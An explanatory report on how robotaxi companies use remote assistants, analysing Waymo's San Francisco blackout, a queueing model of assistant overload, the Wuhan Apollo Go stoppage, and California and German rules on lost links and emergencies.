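The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* collected further figures from the companies. The table combines them with the letters.

| Company | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Response to a lost link |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
| May Mobility | 100–140, at worst 500 | Not disclosed |
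| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to it | Moves to or stays in a safe position and stops |
| Nuro | 200 | Comes to a "safe state" |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | 150 to American staff, 250 to staff abroad | Keeps driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over |
| Zoox | At worst 333 | Can pull over without help |

Markey's office treats these delays as a serious risk, citing research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The delays matter less for remote assistance. If images take 250 milliseconds to reach an agent abroad and the reply takes as long to return, that adds half a second to an exchange that Waymo says takes seconds. Half a second matters little to a car waiting at a junction, and a moving car still has to avoid collisions itself. The wait for a free agent can be hundreds of times longer.

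In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, though not all the cars are on the road at once. Roughly half of the agents were in the Philippines. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

The staffing figure gives only a loose upper limit on how often Waymo's cars get remote help. The cars drove about 4 million miles a week, or 24,000 an hour. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents could give at most 8,400 answers an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles of driving. The real rate could be far lower, because a company needs spare staff for busy periods.

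### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday. The cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked staff for confirmation first. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

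According to Waymo's (2026) filing with California's utilities regulator, some traffic signals were out by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' confirmation requests rose well above their usual level, replies slowed, and some cars waited at junctions for answers. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5.55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and after more than 96% of these the car drove on by itself. Some stops were due to ordinary congestion, and not all were at dark signals, so dividing 1,593 by 7,000 would not give a failure rate for dark junctions.

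*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved Waymos blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. A Waymo also blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A similar failure had occurred during another emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls without getting an effective response and the mayor had to text the company.

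Waymo's and the city's accounts differ in places. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city documented at least four. Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2.20 p.m. and had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic. That was well before the surge that Waymo describes, so a backlog that began at 5 p.m. cannot explain why the car stopped.

Most of the incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Stopping new rides does not clear the streets, because cars still have to drive to a parking place or depot, perhaps through more dark junctions. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo told a city hearing that it had not immediately cancelled trips in progress because its protocol is to get riders safely to their destinations.

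SFMTA cautions that its records cannot fully separate the effects of the driverless cars from those of the blackout. Emergency calls were about 40% above average, and most did not involve the cars.

### Busy staff or broken links?

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout had knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. Experts told the outlet they suspected the cars had lost contact with the remote staff, an inference they made before Waymo published its explanation.

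At about the same time, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested three possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars might have lost their connections or rejected the advice they received, or the company might have mishandled a flood of requests. Waymo's later account matches the third.

The hotline calls give that account some independent support. Dispatchers got through to Waymo and then waited on hold, so the company was short of people to answer the phone, whether or not the cars were connected. But hotline staff and remote assistants may do different jobs, and some cars could have lost their connections while others waited in the queue. In its filing, Waymo attributes no stops to lost connections, but it also gives no connection data.

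Records from each car could show why it stayed stopped. If a request reached Waymo's servers and waited there for an agent, the staff were overloaded. If the car sent a request that never arrived, the link failed. If the car received an answer and still did not move, it may have rejected the advice or had no room to follow it.

The remedy depends on why the car cannot get help. A second mobile carrier can help when the car has no signal, but not when its request is 300th in the queue, which calls for more assistants.

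Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent software failure in the cars. Waymo's account largely supports this view, although its software generated the requests that overwhelmed its remote staff. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, argued that the event showed a need to regulate the use of remote staff (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

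### How a queue collapses

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars on the road and 40 remote assistants, and each request takes 30 seconds to handle. If each car asks for help once every 30 minutes of driving, the assistants receive about 33 requests a minute. Handling these keeps about 17 of the 40 assistants busy at a time, so a car rarely has to wait.

Suppose the traffic signals go dark and each car requests help once every 3 minutes of driving. If every car kept moving, the fleet would send 333 requests a minute, but 40 people can handle only 80. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue grows until the cars still driving send 80 a minute.

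With N cars, c staff, a handling time s and a driving time D between requests, the average wait W is then

W = Ns/c − s − D

The wait is therefore 1,000 × 0.5/40 − 0.5 − 3 = 9 minutes. At any moment, 240 cars are driving, 40 are getting help and 720 are waiting.

| Driving time between requests | Staff needed | Average wait with 40 staff | Cars waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 17 | Almost none | Almost none |
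| 12 minutes | 40 | Short | Few |
| 6 minutes | 77 | 6 minutes | 480 |
| 3 minutes | 143 | 9 minutes | 720 |
| 1 minute | 334 | 11 minutes | 880 |

The system copes as requests rise from one every 30 minutes to one every 12 minutes, but degrades quickly beyond that. A company could run for years without a serious queue and learn little about what would happen past that limit.

The collapse is also fast. If each car began asking for help every 3 minutes on average, at random times, more than 300 would be waiting after two minutes. The blackout's effects built up more gradually, but a manager who waits for complaints from the street may still act too late.

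Small increases in handling time can also lengthen the wait considerably. If confusing scenes raise handling time from 30 to 45 seconds, the wait increases from 9 minutes to 15. Cars stuck behind other waiting cars may send further requests, and staff may spend time on questions that are already out of date. Smith warns that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays spiral beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause.

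Doubling the staff to 80 would cut the 9-minute wait to just under 3 minutes. Reducing requests to one every 12 minutes would nearly eliminate the wait without hiring anyone. A company that expects the same question from hundreds of cars therefore gains more by answering it once for the whole district than car by car.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main change follows that approach. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces confirmation requests. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise.

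At the city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for its poor communication and said it had improved staffing for major incidents. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company could not say how many people it had added and would not commit to connecting the city's "avoid the area" messages directly to its software. Supervisor Myrna Melgar said afterwards that Waymo's support was adequate "for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

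The San Francisco County Transportation Authority notes that Waymo also declined to tell supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Without that figure, the city cannot tell whether most of the 1,593 stops lasted a little over two minutes or much longer. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to let cities test them in joint exercises.

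Marking a blackout region should prevent many requests if the next emergency resembles the last one. But the mark has to reach the cars over a network that may fail in the same power cut. A car could instead use a stored rule, such as treating several dark traffic signals in a row as a blackout. Marking the region would also do little in an earthquake, when cars might need different instructions for rubble, crowds and closed bridges.

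### The Wuhan stoppage

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, operated by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in Wuhan. Police cited a system failure, while customer service cited a network problem.

The descriptions of a system failure and a network problem could refer to the same fault. If a company's central server stops responding, the company has a system failure, and each car has what looks like a network problem. They could also refer to different faults, such as a software error in the cars and a broken mobile link. Neither description explains why the cars responded by stopping where they did.

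The Wuhan incident is therefore mainly evidence that cars with the same software and central services can fail together, and only weak evidence about the danger of poor mobile coverage.

### Stop, pull over or finish the trip?

A car that loses its link can do three things, and the best choice depends partly on whether it can still drive safely alone.

**Stopping in the lane** is the simplest response and may be the only one available if the car's sensors are no longer reliable. But it blocks other traffic, including ambulances.

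Level 4 automation requires a car to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. Smith says a car that merely pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably should not qualify. He wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard, so that stopping alone is not enough.

**Pulling over** keeps the lane clear, and most companies that disclosed how their cars respond describe some version of it. The car has to find a legal, reachable space without help, which is difficult on a narrow street or a bridge. When hundreds of cars pull over at once, the later ones may have no space at the kerb.

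**Finishing the trip** gets the passenger home and removes the car from the area. It makes sense if the link has failed but the car's sensors and software are working normally. However, the car may later meet a situation it cannot resolve, perhaps in a worse place to stop. If it cannot determine why it lost contact, it also cannot predict whether remote help will return before then.

Assessing safety one car at a time can miss the difference between scattered and simultaneous stops. Suppose each of 1,000 cars spends 0.1% of its operating time stopped in a lane. If the stops are independent, one car is stopped on average, and the chance that ten or more are stopped at a given moment is about one in nine million. Other traffic can usually get around a single stopped car.

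But if one shared fault causes all the stops, the same 0.1% means that all 1,000 cars stop together for nearly nine hours in a year of continuous operation. Each car's average is unchanged, but the stops now block streets and delay ambulances instead of being a minor nuisance.

Robotaxis can also block each other, as Smith noticed in pictures of the San Francisco jams, so staff may have to free particular cars before others can move. An assistant who sees only one car's request cannot work out that order.

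A fleet needs rules that account for how many cars are already stopped. If the company can still communicate with its cars, it can hold them at the kerb before they enter a blackout area, or stop accepting rides while it still has spare staff. If it can't, each car has to rely on stored instructions, such as a list of places to pull over that keeps routes to hospitals and fire stations clear.

### What the rules require

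The testing rules California adopted in April 2026 require a manufacturer to certify that a driverless car has a communication link for seeking remote support. The manufacturer must monitor the link continuously, using a redundant communications network, and describe what the car does if the link fails or weakens. The California DMV does not prescribe a single response, and its definition of a minimal risk condition does not specify where the car should stop.

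From 1 July 2026, the rules also set two time limits for emergencies:

- Staff must answer an emergency official's call within 30 seconds and must understand the car's situation.
- The manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's request.

The first limit directly addresses the dispatcher's 53-minute call, but it applies only to calls from emergency officials. A manufacturer must explain how it decides how many assistants to have available for the cars' own requests, but the rules set no maximum wait. A company could therefore answer every call from the fire service on time while its cars waited 9 minutes for advice. The two-minute limit applies to sending the instruction, and a car without a connection would not receive it.

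Manufacturers must also report when a car becomes immobilized, and whether several of their cars did so at the same time, according to the California State Assembly. A car counts as immobilized only if it is in an active traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. More than 96% of Waymo's 1,593 stops would not count, because they ended with the car driving on. A similar blackout would therefore produce at most a few dozen reports, even if hundreds of other cars had waited in traffic for several minutes.

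Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the driving system remotely and approve manoeuvres that the car proposes. If the radio link to that person breaks, the car must enter a "minimal risk condition", which the law defines as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. The supervisor must then contact any passengers immediately.

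The German definition comes closer to the minimum standard that Smith wants, because a car may not stop in a busy lane if it can reach somewhere safer. But the duty to stop applies to each car separately. If a mobile network failed across a city, every car that lost its connection would have to stop, including those that could have finished their trips safely.
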